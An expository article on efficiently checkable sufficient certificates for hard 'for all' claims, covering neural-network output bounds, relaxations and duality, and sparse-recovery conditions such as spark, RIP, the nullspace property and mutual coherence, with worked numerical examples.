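# Polynomial-time sufficient certificates for properties of neural networks that are too costly to check exactly

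## Claims about all inputs and the idea of a sufficient certificate

A sufficient certificate is a bound or a proof that a computer can check quickly and that establishes a claim whenever the check succeeds. If the check fails, the claim may be true or false. Mathematicians and computer scientists use such certificates when a claim covers too many cases to check one by one, such as the claim that no input within a certain range makes a neural network's output exceed some threshold.

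The method developed in optimisation and theoretical computer science. In signal processing, it consists of simple tests on a matrix, such as mutual coherence, which measures how strongly any two columns overlap. More recently, researchers have used it to compute guaranteed bounds on the outputs of neural networks. It matters for AI safety because much of what people would like to know about a model concerns every input it could receive, and no test suite contains them all.

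### Why "for all" is expensive

A "for all" claim is a claim that every member of some set has a property, so one counterexample refutes it. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from n = 0 to n = 39 but fails at n = 40, which gives 1681, or 41 × 41. Checking the first forty cases therefore proved nothing about the next one.

Many properties that people want from a neural network have this form. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) lists several. An image classifier is robust if its predicted class stays the same under every sufficiently small change to every image in a given set. A network that decides on loans is fair, in one narrow sense, if any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. A small network can safely replace a large one if the two pick the same class on every input that matters.

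A feed-forward network, the simplest kind, is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector of biases, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero; the last layer usually omits it. Bollig gives a tiny example with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, which computes

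max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. This one line of algebra proves the result for infinitely many inputs.

The structure of a ReLU network reduces a claim about infinitely many inputs to finitely many cases. Every ReLU unit is either on (it passes its value through) or off (it outputs zero), and once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to bound. But N units allow up to 2ᴺ patterns, and at N = 300 that exceeds the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

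Complexity theory describes the asymmetry between refuting and proving with two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and co-NP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The question "Is there an input on which this network's output exceeds t?" is in NP because such an input is itself the proof, which can be checked by running the network on it. A question is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof of this kind. The question "Does the output stay at or below t on every input?" is in co-NP because a counterexample proves a "no", but a "yes" has no obvious short proof. Whether every "yes" to a co-NP question has a short proof is an open problem, and most specialists expect that the answer is no.

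A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. This would mean that P = NP, which few theorists believe. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Many individual "for all" claims have short proofs, and the method of sufficient certificates depends on this.

### The general scheme

Suppose the claim is h ≤ t, where t is a chosen threshold and h is the hard quantity, which takes exponential time to compute exactly by known methods. For a network, h might be the largest output over the input domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. The verifier instead computes a number b that must satisfy h ≤ b for every object the verifier might receive. If b ≤ t, then h ≤ b ≤ t and the claim holds. If b > t, the verifier returns "unknown", because h could lie on either side of t.

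The usual way to get such a b is to solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimum bounds that of the hard one. When h is a maximum over a complicated set, one can enlarge the set until the maximum is easy to compute. This cannot lower the maximum, so the result is an upper bound on h. In *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019) study this method on random matrices. They require a certification algorithm to return a valid bound for every input, even one that would almost never occur.

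The difference b − h is the relaxation gap. A correct bound is vacuous if its gap is too wide for it to settle whether the property holds. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes the bounds that fast methods produce on larger models as too loose to use. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large for a broad family of relaxations, those that treat a ReLU network one layer at a time.

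A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, complete if it certifies every true one, and tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the object. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines soundness and completeness this way. *FAME* (2026) describes them as the absence of false positives and of false negatives, and uses "don't know" for the case where a property holds but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

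Unless P = NP, no verifier for an NP-hard quantity can be sound, complete and polynomial-time, because a sound and complete verifier decides every instance correctly, which NP-hardness rules out in polynomial time. The same conclusion follows from the verifier's bound. Let h be the hard quantity and b the verifier's upper bound on it, so h ≤ b. A verifier that is complete at every threshold must certify the true claim h ≤ h, which requires b ≤ h. Then b = h, so the verifier has computed the hard quantity.

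A verification method therefore has to give up tractability, soundness or completeness. Some researchers give up tractability. *E-Globe* (2026) explains that their complete verifiers either certify a network or produce a counterexample in every instance, by searching in principle through all the activation patterns, but scale poorly to large networks. Giving up soundness is worse in most applications, because people act on certificates and a false one can lead them to do something they shouldn't, whereas an "unknown" result leads to further work or a lost opportunity. The remaining option is to give up completeness.

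Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound and very fast, but useless. Completeness alone is just as easy, since a program can certify everything. A sound verifier is useful if it often certifies the true claims that people care about. How often it does so depends on the size of the gap on the objects they actually have.

Even a bound that is always close to the true value can be hard to compute. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) considers a maximum over two vectors of signs that arises when one certifies attention, the component of a language model that moves information between positions in a text. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can return an upper bound within a fixed factor below 17/16 of the true value (a margin of about 6 per cent) for every integer matrix. Better bounds on particular matrices remain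 possible.

### A worked example

Let A be a symmetric n × n matrix, and let h be the largest value of xᵀAx over all vectors x whose n entries are each +1 or −1. There are 2ⁿ such vectors.

This maximum is NP-hard to compute because the maximum-cut problem is a special case of it. That problem is to split a network of points and links into two groups of points so that the number of links between the groups, called the cut, is as large as possible. Each point gets +1 or −1 according to its group, and the matrix has −1 wherever two points share a link and 0 everywhere else. Then h equals four times the largest cut minus twice the total number of links, by an identity in *Stiefel optimization is NP-hard* (2025).

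A fast bound comes from relaxing the requirement that each of the n entries of x is 1 or −1. The relaxation allows any real entries whose squares add up to n, which includes every vector of signs. For all these vectors, xᵀAx is at most n·λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of A, so b = n·λmax. Kunisky (2020), in *Positivity-preserving extensions of sum-of-squares pseudomoments over the hypercube*, calls this the spectral certificate. Standard software computes it in time that grows roughly as n³.

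Now take the 3 × 3 matrix with 0 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Multiplying out, and using the fact that each xᵢ² equals 1, gives

xᵀAx = −2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) = 3 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

Three signs add up to ±1 or ±3. The six sign vectors with sum ±1 give the value 2, and the two with sum ±3 give −6, so h = 2. The cut formula also gives 2, because the best division of a triangle separates two of the three links, and 4·2 − 2·3 = 2.

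The bound depends on the eigenvalues of A. Multiplying A by the vector (1, 1, 1) gives −2 times that vector, and A leaves any vector whose entries sum to zero unchanged. The eigenvalues are therefore −2, 1 and 1. The largest is 1, so b = 3·1 = 3, and the relaxation gap is 1.

| Threshold t | Is h ≤ t? | Is b ≤ t? | Verifier returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | yes | yes | certified |
| 2.5 | yes | no | unknown |
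| 1.5 | no | no | unknown |

The rows for 2.5 and 1.5 both give "unknown", although one claim is true and the other is false. An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence of a violation.

The gap arises because the enlarged set contains vectors such as (√1.5, −√1.5, 0), whose entries sum to zero and which reach the value 3. Three signs cannot sum to zero, because a sum of three odd numbers is odd. The square of their sum is therefore at least 1, so xᵀAx is at most 2, which is below the threshold of 2.5. This argument is a better certificate than the eigenvalue method, which could not prove that the threshold holds.

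Nobody can count on such a trick for large matrices. Bandeira and colleagues study large symmetric matrices with random entries, scaled so that the largest eigenvalue is near 2. The true maximum over sign vectors, divided by n, is near 1.526, so the eigenvalue bound is about 31 per cent too high. They argue that no polynomial-time method can certify a bound noticeably below 2 on typical matrices of this type. Their argument relies on a widely used but unproved method for predicting which problems are hard, so it is strong evidence but not a proof. Finding a good sign vector is much easier. An algorithm by Andrea Montanari gets as close to 1.526 as one likes, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics. Someone could therefore have a nearly optimal vector and no efficient way to confirm that it is nearly optimal.

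### Weak duality, or certificates that a stranger can check

The eigenvalue bound is one of a family of upper bounds on h. Call a diagonal matrix D with entries ν₁, …, νₙ admissible if xᵀ(D − A)x is never negative for any real vector x. For a sign vector, xᵀDx equals ν₁ + … + νₙ, so xᵀAx cannot exceed that sum, and every admissible D gives an upper bound on h. Finding the admissible D with the smallest sum is the dual problem, and the original maximisation is the primal problem. Weak duality is the fact that any admissible solution of the dual bounds every solution of the primal. Setting all the entries equal to λmax gives the eigenvalue bound, as Optimization Lab's lecture notes *Duality* show for the equivalent minimisation problem.

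Certificates are useful in practice because the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever found them. The search for the numbers may use secret or buggy software, but the recipient only has to confirm that xᵀ(D − A)x is never negative, a routine polynomial-time computation, and add up n numbers. In the 3 × 3 example, the certificate is (1, 1, 1). Every entry of D − A is then 1, so the recipient can check the bound of 3 by eye, since xᵀ(D − A)x equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², which cannot be negative.

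No other choice of ν₁, ν₂ and ν₃ could have closed the gap in this example. *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) states the primal form of the standard relaxation, in which a matrix X with ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues replaces the sign vector, and the trace of AX replaces xᵀAx. The matrix with ones on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else meets both conditions and gives the value 3. Weak duality also applies to this relaxed problem, so no admissible ν₁ + ν₂ + ν₃ can be smaller than 3.

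Squares work as certificates well beyond this example. Parrilo's *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems* starts with the problem of deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is ever negative, which is NP-hard once the degree reaches four. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, and for a fixed degree a computer can search for such an expression efficiently. Again, some true claims have no such certificate. The Motzkin form, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + z⁶ − 3x²y²z², is never negative, because the average of its first three terms is at least their geometric mean, x²y²z², but it is not a sum of squares of polynomials.

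### Reading the weights and watching the outputs

All of these certificates use a full description of the object, either the entries of the matrix or the coefficients of the polynomial. A neural network's description consists of its weights, its biases and the way its layers connect. A verifier that reads the weights works from this description, while a test that only observes outputs runs the network on inputs and records the results without using the description.

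A second small network in Bollig's notes illustrates the difference. It has the same shape as the one that computes the maximum, but its weights are less tidy. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. Someone who saw only these outputs would reasonably guess that the network computes the larger of its two inputs, with a small error. However, the three hidden units can only output zero or a positive number, and the output layer multiplies these values by 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 and then adds 0.07. This proves that the output is at least 0.07 on all of the infinitely many possible inputs. It also shows that the guess is wrong, because the maximum can be negative. On (−10, −10), all three hidden units output zero and the network returns 0.07, while the maximum is −10.

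A careful tester would have remembered to try negative numbers with two inputs, but with thousands of inputs it is much harder to know what one has forgotten to try. Even careful testing cannot prove a "for all" claim over a continuous range from outputs alone, without further assumptions about the network. For any finite list of test inputs from that range, one can construct another ReLU network that agrees with the original on the whole list but breaks the claim somewhere in between.

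Tests can prove that a property fails, which sufficient certificates cannot do. One counterexample is conclusive, and even when an attack fails, the highest value it found is a lower bound on h. In the matrix example, trying the vector (1, 1, −1) gives 2, which together with the eigenvalue bound places h between 2 and 3. The gap between the lower bound from search and the upper bound from certification shows how much remains unknown.

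A method that reads the weights can also work without relaxations. Bollig translates a ReLU network into an equivalent logical formula, in which each unit with incoming value z and output y becomes the condition "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". The translation takes polynomial time, and an algorithm can then decide the resulting claim exactly. This last step can take much longer, because each unit can double the number of combinations of cases to check.

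A proof from the weights also applies only to the network as the verifier models it. A deployed network runs on particular hardware, often at reduced numerical precision, and rounding can change its outputs, so it can behave differently even when a proof about the full-precision model is valid. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this discrepancy to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

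## Sparse recovery and the cost of checking a matrix exactly

Sparse recovery is the problem of reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, given that most of those entries are zero. Success depends on the matrix that describes the measuring device. The properties this matrix needs are easy to state, but every known method of checking them exactly takes exponential time.

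Let x be a vector of n real numbers, of which at most k are non-zero. The device returns m numbers y = Ax, where A is a known m × n matrix and m is smaller than n. Infinitely many vectors fit the same y, so we need to use the sparsity of x to recover it. Photographs, for example, become nearly sparse after a suitable change of basis, which is why they compress well. In medical imaging, each measurement takes time, and Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) report in *Mathematics of Data Science* that methods based on sparse recovery can in certain cases cut MRI scan time by a factor of six or more.

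If we knew which k entries of x are non-zero, we could find their values by solving a small linear system. Otherwise, the obvious approach is to look for the solution of Az = y with the fewest non-zero entries. Finding this solution is NP-hard, and Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, knew of no general method other than trying every subset of columns. For n = 1000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten columns.

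### Replacing the search with a linear program

The usual substitute is to minimise the ℓ1 norm, ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |zₙ|, over all z with Az = y. This problem can be written as a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time. The linear program replaces z with p − q, where p and q have no negative entries, and minimises the sum of all the entries of p and q. At an optimum, p and q are never both positive in the same position, because lowering both by the same amount would reduce the sum without changing z. The minimised sum therefore equals ‖z‖₁.

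Minimising the ℓ1 norm favours sparse vectors because the region ‖z‖₁ ≤ r has its corners on the coordinate axes. As r grows from zero, the region tends to meet the set of solutions first at a corner or on a low-dimensional face, where many entries of z are zero.

The linear program sometimes fails to return the sparsest solution. Let A have the columns (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and let x = (0, 0, 3), so that y = Ax = (3, 3). This x is the only solution with a single non-zero entry. But (1, 1, 0) is also a solution, and its ℓ1 norm is 2, while that of x is 3, so the program returns the wrong vector. If the third column is (3, 3) instead, the same x gives y = (9, 9). The solutions are then the vectors (t, t, 3 − t), and their ℓ1 norm 2|t| + |3 − t| is smallest at t = 0, so the program recovers x.

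Weak duality gives a quick certificate of this success. Suppose a vector u has an inner product of at most 1 in absolute value with every column of A. Then u·y is at most ‖z‖₁ for any solution z, because u·y is a weighted sum of the entries of z with weights between −1 and 1. For the repaired matrix, u = (1/6, 1/6) has inner products 1/2, 1/2 and 1 with the columns, and u·y = 3. Every solution therefore has an ℓ₁ norm of at least 3, and x has a norm of exactly 3. Only the third column has an inner product of 1 with u, so any solution with norm 3 must have zeros in the other two positions, and x is the only such solution.

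Such a u depends only on the positions and signs of the non-zero entries of x, so one certificate covers every vector with the same pattern. For n = 1000 and k = 10, there are about 2.7 × 10²⁶ patterns with exactly ten non-zero entries. Whoever builds the device does not know in advance which pattern will occur, so they need a guarantee for all of them, which has to come from a property of A.

### Spark, the nullspace property and RIP

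The spark of A is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, or equivalently

spark(A) = min { ‖v‖₀ : Av = 0, v ≠ 0 },

where ‖v‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of v. If spark(A) > 2k, no two k-sparse vectors have the same measurements. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and A would send it to zero. The converse also holds. If some 2k or fewer columns are dependent, Candes and Tao split the dependency into two halves and move one to the other side of the equation, which produces two different sparse vectors with the same y. A large spark guarantees only that the answer is unique, and gives no fast way to find it. In the failed example above the spark is 3, which exceeds 2k = 2, yet the linear program returned the wrong vector.

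The nullspace property of order k is the exact condition for the linear program to succeed. It requires

‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁ for every v ≠ 0 with Av = 0 and every set S of k positions,

where v_S keeps the entries of v in S and sets the others to zero, and v_Sᶜ does the opposite. To see that this is sufficient, let x be zero outside S and let z = x + v be another solution. Inside S, adding v can reduce the norm of x by at most ‖v_S‖₁, and outside S it adds ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁, which is more. So z has a larger norm than x. The condition is also necessary. If some v violates it, then v_S and −v_Sᶜ have the same measurements, and the second has a norm no larger than the first, so the program cannot single out the k-sparse vector v_S. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) gives this equivalence as the link between the nullspace property and exact recovery.

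Let αₖ be the largest share of ‖v‖₁ that any k entries of v can hold, over all non-zero v with Av = 0. The property holds exactly when αₖ < 1/2. In the failed example, the matrix sends only the multiples of (1, 1, −3) to zero, so α₁ = 3/5. With the longer third column, it sends only the multiples of (1, 1, −1) to zero, so α₁ = 1/3.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) of order k with constant δ requires

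(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every k-sparse x,

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Equivalently, for every set S of k columns, the eigenvalues of A_SᵀA_S must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where A_S is the submatrix with those columns. The smallest δ that works is δₖ. If δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414, the linear program recovers every k-sparse vector exactly. Under conditions of this kind recovery is also stable: when the measurements contain noise, a version of the program that tolerates a small mismatch gives a correspondingly small error. Later work relaxed the threshold, and a result of Cai and Zhang allows any δ₂ₖ below √(1/2), about 0.707.

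Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer prove exact recovery for δ₂ₖ < 1/3 by deriving the nullspace property. They take a non-zero vector h with Ah = 0 and sort its entries by size into blocks of k. RIP makes the images of any two blocks nearly perpendicular. Because Ah = 0, the image of the block of largest entries must cancel the images of all the others. This is possible only if that block is small compared with the rest, and the calculation shows that its ℓ₁ norm is less than half of ‖h‖₁.

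RIP is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Multiplying A by 10 doesn't change which vectors A sends to zero or what the linear program outputs, but it makes ‖Ax‖² a hundred times larger, so the scaled matrix can fail to satisfy RIP for any δ below 1.

All of these conditions quantify over subsets of columns. The table gives the number of subsets that a direct check would examine for n = 1000 and k = 10.

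| Condition | Subsets of columns | Guarantee for every 10-sparse x |
|---|---|---|
| spark(A) > 20 | 3.4 × 10⁴¹ | y determines x |
| α₁₀ < 1/2 | 2.6 × 10²³ | the linear program finds x |
| δ₂₀ < 0.414 | 3.4 × 10⁴¹ | the linear program finds x, and noise does limited harm |

At a trillion subsets per second, the checks that involve twenty columns would take about 10²² years. The nullspace check needs up to 2¹⁰ linear programs per subset, one for each choice of signs. For any fixed k, these counts grow only as a power of n, so the difficulty arises when k grows with the matrix size.

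### Proofs that the exact checks are hard

A problem that involves many subsets is not necessarily hard, since an algorithm may not need to check them all. For years, researchers said that computing the spark was NP-hard without giving a proof. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved it in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, and noted that a 1995 proof by Leonid Khachiyan for a special case seemed to have gone unnoticed.

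Tillmann and Pfetsch's proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains q points that are all linked to one another. They build a matrix with a column for each link and a row for each point, and in each column they put a 1 in the rows of the link's two endpoints. Below these rows they add q(q − 1)/2 − q − 1 rows of powers of very large, distinct whole numbers, which prevent accidental dependencies. For q = 5, a clique has ten links, and their columns have non-zero entries in only five point rows and four added rows. Ten columns in nine rows must be dependent. Conversely, they show that a dependent set of ten or fewer columns can arise only from a clique. A fast way to compute the spark would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether the clique exists.

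The same hardness applies to the nullspace property. If some k columns are dependent, the nullspace of A contains a nonzero vector with all its mass on those k entries, so αₖ = 1. Otherwise αₖ < 1. A fast algorithm for computing αₖ could therefore be used to determine whether the spark is at most k.

For RIP, Tillmann and Pfetsch used much the same argument that Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues found independently in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (2012). Both groups use a single question about RIP to decide whether spark(B) ≤ k, where B is an m × n integer matrix with entries at most P in absolute value.

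1. Let C be the smallest power of two that is at least P√(mn), and let A = B/C. Scaling does not affect which columns are dependent. It does ensure that ‖Ax‖ ≤ ‖x‖ for every x, so the upper inequality in RIP always holds and only the lower one matters.
2. Suppose spark(B) ≤ k. Then Ax = 0 for some non-zero k-sparse x. The lower inequality would require (1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ 0, which is false for every δ below 1, so RIP fails.
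3. Suppose instead that spark(B) > k, and take any k columns B_S. They are independent, so the determinant of B_SᵀB_S is positive. It is also a whole number, because all the entries are, so it is at least 1.
4. The determinant is the product of the k eigenvalues, and none of these exceeds kmP². The smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least 1/(kmP²)ᵏ⁻¹. After division by C², every eigenvalue of A_SᵀA_S is at least ε = 1/(C²(kmP²)ᵏ⁻¹). This holds for every S, so A satisfies RIP of order k with δ = 1 − ε.
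5. The question "Does A satisfy RIP of order k with constant 1 − ε?" therefore has the answer "yes" exactly when spark(B) > k. Although ε is minute, the number of digits needed to write it down grows only polynomially, so a polynomial-time RIP checker would decide an NP-hard problem.

The weakness of this argument is that δ is very close to 1. For a 10 × 20 matrix with entries 0, 1 and −1, and k = 5, the formula gives C = 16 and ε = 1/(256 × 50⁴), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof therefore shows that it is hard to check whether RIP holds with δ = 0.9999999994, while recovery needs a constant nearer to 0.4 or 0.7. Tillmann and Pfetsch acknowledged this limitation. They also noted that their nullspace result concerns the threshold αₖ < 1, whereas recovery depends on αₖ < 1/2.

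Weed (2017), in *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard*, showed that RIP is hard to certify even approximately. For every δ between 0 and 1, there are constants λ₁ and λ₂, both greater than 1, such that it is NP-hard to tell matrices with RIP of order k and constant δ from matrices that fail RIP even at the lower order k/λ₁ and with the looser constant λ₂δ. So unless P = NP, no sound polynomial-time verifier can certify even the weaker property for every matrix that has the stronger one. The theorem does not show that λ₁ and λ₂ are large, so it does not rule out polynomial-time verifiers that lose a bigger factor.

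*Inapproximability of Finding Sparse Vectors in Codes, Subspaces, and Lattices* (Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and colleagues, 2024) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the spark within any constant factor, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The best approximation algorithm it cites can be wrong by a factor of order n/log n, which is little better than the trivial bounds of 1 and n on the spark of a matrix with n linearly dependent columns.

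### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many matrices may still be easy to check. A matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 satisfies RIP with δ = 0, which anyone can confirm by computing the inner products of its columns. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues note that when k is small, the inner products of pairs of columns also prove RIP for matrices whose columns overlap only slightly.

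The hardness of computing RIP constants does not depend on the enormous numbers in the clique construction, which no real device would produce. Tillmann and Pfetsch use a different construction to show that computing δₖ remains NP-hard even when the entries are no larger than a polynomial in the size of the matrix. They take the hardness results as a reason to look for computable bounds on δₖ and αₖ instead of exact polynomial-time algorithms. An upper bound on αₖ below 1/2 is enough to prove recovery.

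### Random matrices, and the one actually drawn

Many matrices satisfy these conditions. Suppose the entries of A are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer prove that, for some constant c, if m ≥ c·k·log(n/k), then with high probability the linear program recovers every k-sparse vector. RIP also holds with high probability for m of this order.

The logarithm comes from the number of sets of k columns, which grows roughly like the exponential of k·log(n/k). For any fixed set, the chance of a badly distorted length falls exponentially with m. Once m exceeds a suitable multiple of k·log(n/k), the failure probabilities of all the sets add up to very little, so the proof covers every set without examining any of them individually.

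The constants in such proofs can be poor. For Gaussian matrices with half as many rows as columns, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery for k up to about 0.00023n in the limit of large matrices, which is 230 non-zero entries for a million columns. In their experiments the linear program succeeded up to about 0.17n, or 170,000 entries. These figures are not quite comparable, because the theorem covers every sparse vector and an experiment tries only some. But part of the gap comes from RIP itself. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, obtained better constants for Gaussian matrices with a proof that avoids RIP. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, found that RIP gave dramatically weaker results for these matrices than two other methods of analysis. Even knowing δ₂ₖ exactly would often not be enough to confirm recovery that does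 occur.

According to Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, it appears very difficult to construct explicit matrices that have RIP for k much above √m, although almost every Gaussian matrix has it for much larger k. The only explicit construction they know of that exceeds √m without unproved assumptions is by Jean Bourgain and colleagues, and it reaches m raised to a power only slightly greater than 1/2.

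"With high probability" describes the procedure that draws the matrix. The theorem does not prove whether a particular matrix, once drawn, satisfies RIP. This hardly matters to an engineer who uses a trustworthy random number generator and can make the chance of failure negligible. But in most applications the physics of the device determines much of the matrix, so the Gaussian theorem does not apply to it.

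The theorem also gives no guarantee to a recipient who did not see the matrix being drawn. Suppose a supplier generates a Gaussian matrix and then replaces its last column with the sum of twenty other columns, divided by √20. Each entry of the new column still has the right Gaussian distribution, so the column looks normal on its own. But these 21 columns are now linearly dependent, so two different vectors with at most eleven non-zero entries have identical measurements. A fast test may well detect this particular change, but to rule out every such flaw, the recipient needs a proof about the specific matrix received. The worst-case theorems do not settle whether efficient proofs exist for typical random matrices, because that is a question of average-case hardness.

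## Mutual coherence as a fast sufficient test

The mutual coherence of a matrix measures how strongly its two most similar columns overlap. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, define it as

μ(A) = max |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖aⱼ‖) over all pairs i ≠ j,

where a₁, …, aₙ are the columns of A and ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is their inner product. If every column has length 1, μ is simply the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. It is 0 when all the columns are perpendicular and 1 when two of them are parallel. A small μ guarantees a small RIP constant, a large spark and exact recovery by the linear program.

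Computing μ takes n(n − 1)/2 inner products, one per pair of columns, each requiring m multiplications. Of the three best-known conditions for sparse recovery (mutual coherence, RIP and the nullspace property), Tillmann and Pfetsch describe only mutual coherence as easy to evaluate.

The running example is the 256 × 512 matrix A = [I, H]. Its left half is the identity matrix, whose columns e₁, …, e₂₅₆ are spikes, with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0. Its right half is a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s with perpendicular columns, divided by 16 so that its columns h₁, …, h₂₅₆ have length 1. The array grows from the single entry 1 to 256 rows in eight doublings, each of which replaces the current array M with one that has M, M in the top half and M, −M in the bottom half. A matrix like A often serves as a dictionary, a collection of vectors that are combined to build signals.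 The signal is then y = Ax, and x lists how much of each spike and each ±1 pattern the signal contains.

Two columns from the same half of A are perpendicular, and the inner product of a spike and a pattern is one entry of the pattern, either 1/16 or −1/16, so μ = 1/16. Without using this structure, a program would compute 130,816 inner products, which takes about 33 million multiplications and well under a second. Checking directly that y determines every 8-sparse x requires going through about 8 × 10²⁹ sets of 16 columns, which would take about 27 billion years at a trillion sets per second.

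### From overlaps to guarantees

For any set S of k columns of A, each scaled to length 1, the Gram matrix G = A_SᵀA_S is the k × k matrix of their inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1, and its other entries are at most μ in absolute value.

1. Gershgorin's theorem locates the eigenvalues of G. Suppose Gv = λv, and let vᵢ be the entry of v with the largest absolute value. Row i of this equation gives (λ − 1)vᵢ = Σ Gᵢⱼvⱼ, where the sum runs over the other k − 1 positions j. Dividing by vᵢ, and using |vⱼ| ≤ |vᵢ|, gives |λ − 1| ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ| ≤ (k − 1)μ.
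2. Every eigenvalue of G therefore lies between 1 − (k − 1)μ and 1 + (k − 1)μ. This holds for every choice of k columns, so δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ.
3. If (k − 1)μ < 1, all the eigenvalues are positive and the k columns are linearly independent. A dependent set of p columns must have (p − 1)μ ≥ 1, so spark(A) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.
4. If k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, then 2k < spark(A), so no two k-sparse vectors have the same measurements.

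For the example, δ₁₆ ≤ 15/16 and spark(A) ≥ 17, and every 8-sparse x is the only 8-sparse vector with its measurements.

The linear program succeeds in the same range of k, by a short argument about the vectors that A sends to zero. If Av = 0, then AᵀAv = 0 as well. Row i of that equation expresses vᵢ as minus the sum of the other entries, each multiplied by an inner product of size at most μ. So |vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), which rearranges to

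|vᵢ| ≤ μ‖v‖₁ / (1 + μ).

Each entry makes up at most μ/(1 + μ) of the total, so any k entries make up at most kμ/(1 + μ). This upper bound on the nullspace constant αₖ is below 1/2 exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. In the example, each entry makes up at most 1/17 of the total, so any eight make up at most 8/17. This is below 1/2, so the linear program recovers every 8-sparse vector.

Deriving the guarantee through RIP instead would make it weaker. With δ₂ₖ ≤ (2k − 1)/16, the threshold of 0.414 certifies recovery only up to k = 3, and the later threshold of 0.707 only up to k = 6.

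David Donoho and Xiaoming Huo had already proved recovery for two orthonormal bases under the condition k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) and *Sparse representations in unions of bases* (Gribonval and Nielsen) extended the theory to general dictionaries. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) showed that the same condition also suffices for orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step, this algorithm adds the column that overlaps most with the remaining part of y, then refits all the coefficients. The condition guarantees only a minimum level of performance for ℓ1 minimization and orthogonal matching pursuit, and Bruckstein and colleagues warn that the two often behave differently in experiments.

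For the linear program, the theorem applies once the columns are scaled to length 1, as at the start, or equivalently once the program minimises the sum of |zᵢ|·‖aᵢ‖. The previous section's matrix with columns (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) shows why this matters. Its coherence is 1/√2, so (1 + 1/μ)/2 is about 1.2, and applying the test without the scaling would wrongly certify recovery at k = 1, where the program returned the wrong vector. With the weights, the sum is 3√2, or about 4.2, for the right vector and 6 for the wrong one, so the program returns the right one. Spark and uniqueness don't depend on the lengths of the columns.

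### How much the test misses

The true spark of the example is 32, nearly twice the certified 17. An explicit set of 32 dependent columns shows that it is no larger. Before the division by 16, the first 16 columns of the Hadamard matrix are a stack of 16 copies of the 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix. The first row of that smaller matrix consists of sixteen 1s, and every other row has eight 1s and eight −1s. Adding up the 16 columns and dividing by 16 therefore gives 1 in rows 1, 17, 33, …, 241 and 0 everywhere else. But 16 spikes add up to the same vector:

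e₁ + e₁₇ + e₃₃ + … + e₂₄₁ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … + h₁₆.

So the vector with +1 on those 16 spikes, −1 on those 16 patterns and 0 in the other 480 places is in the null space of A. The equation also gives two different 16-sparse vectors with the same measurements, so uniqueness fails at k = 16.

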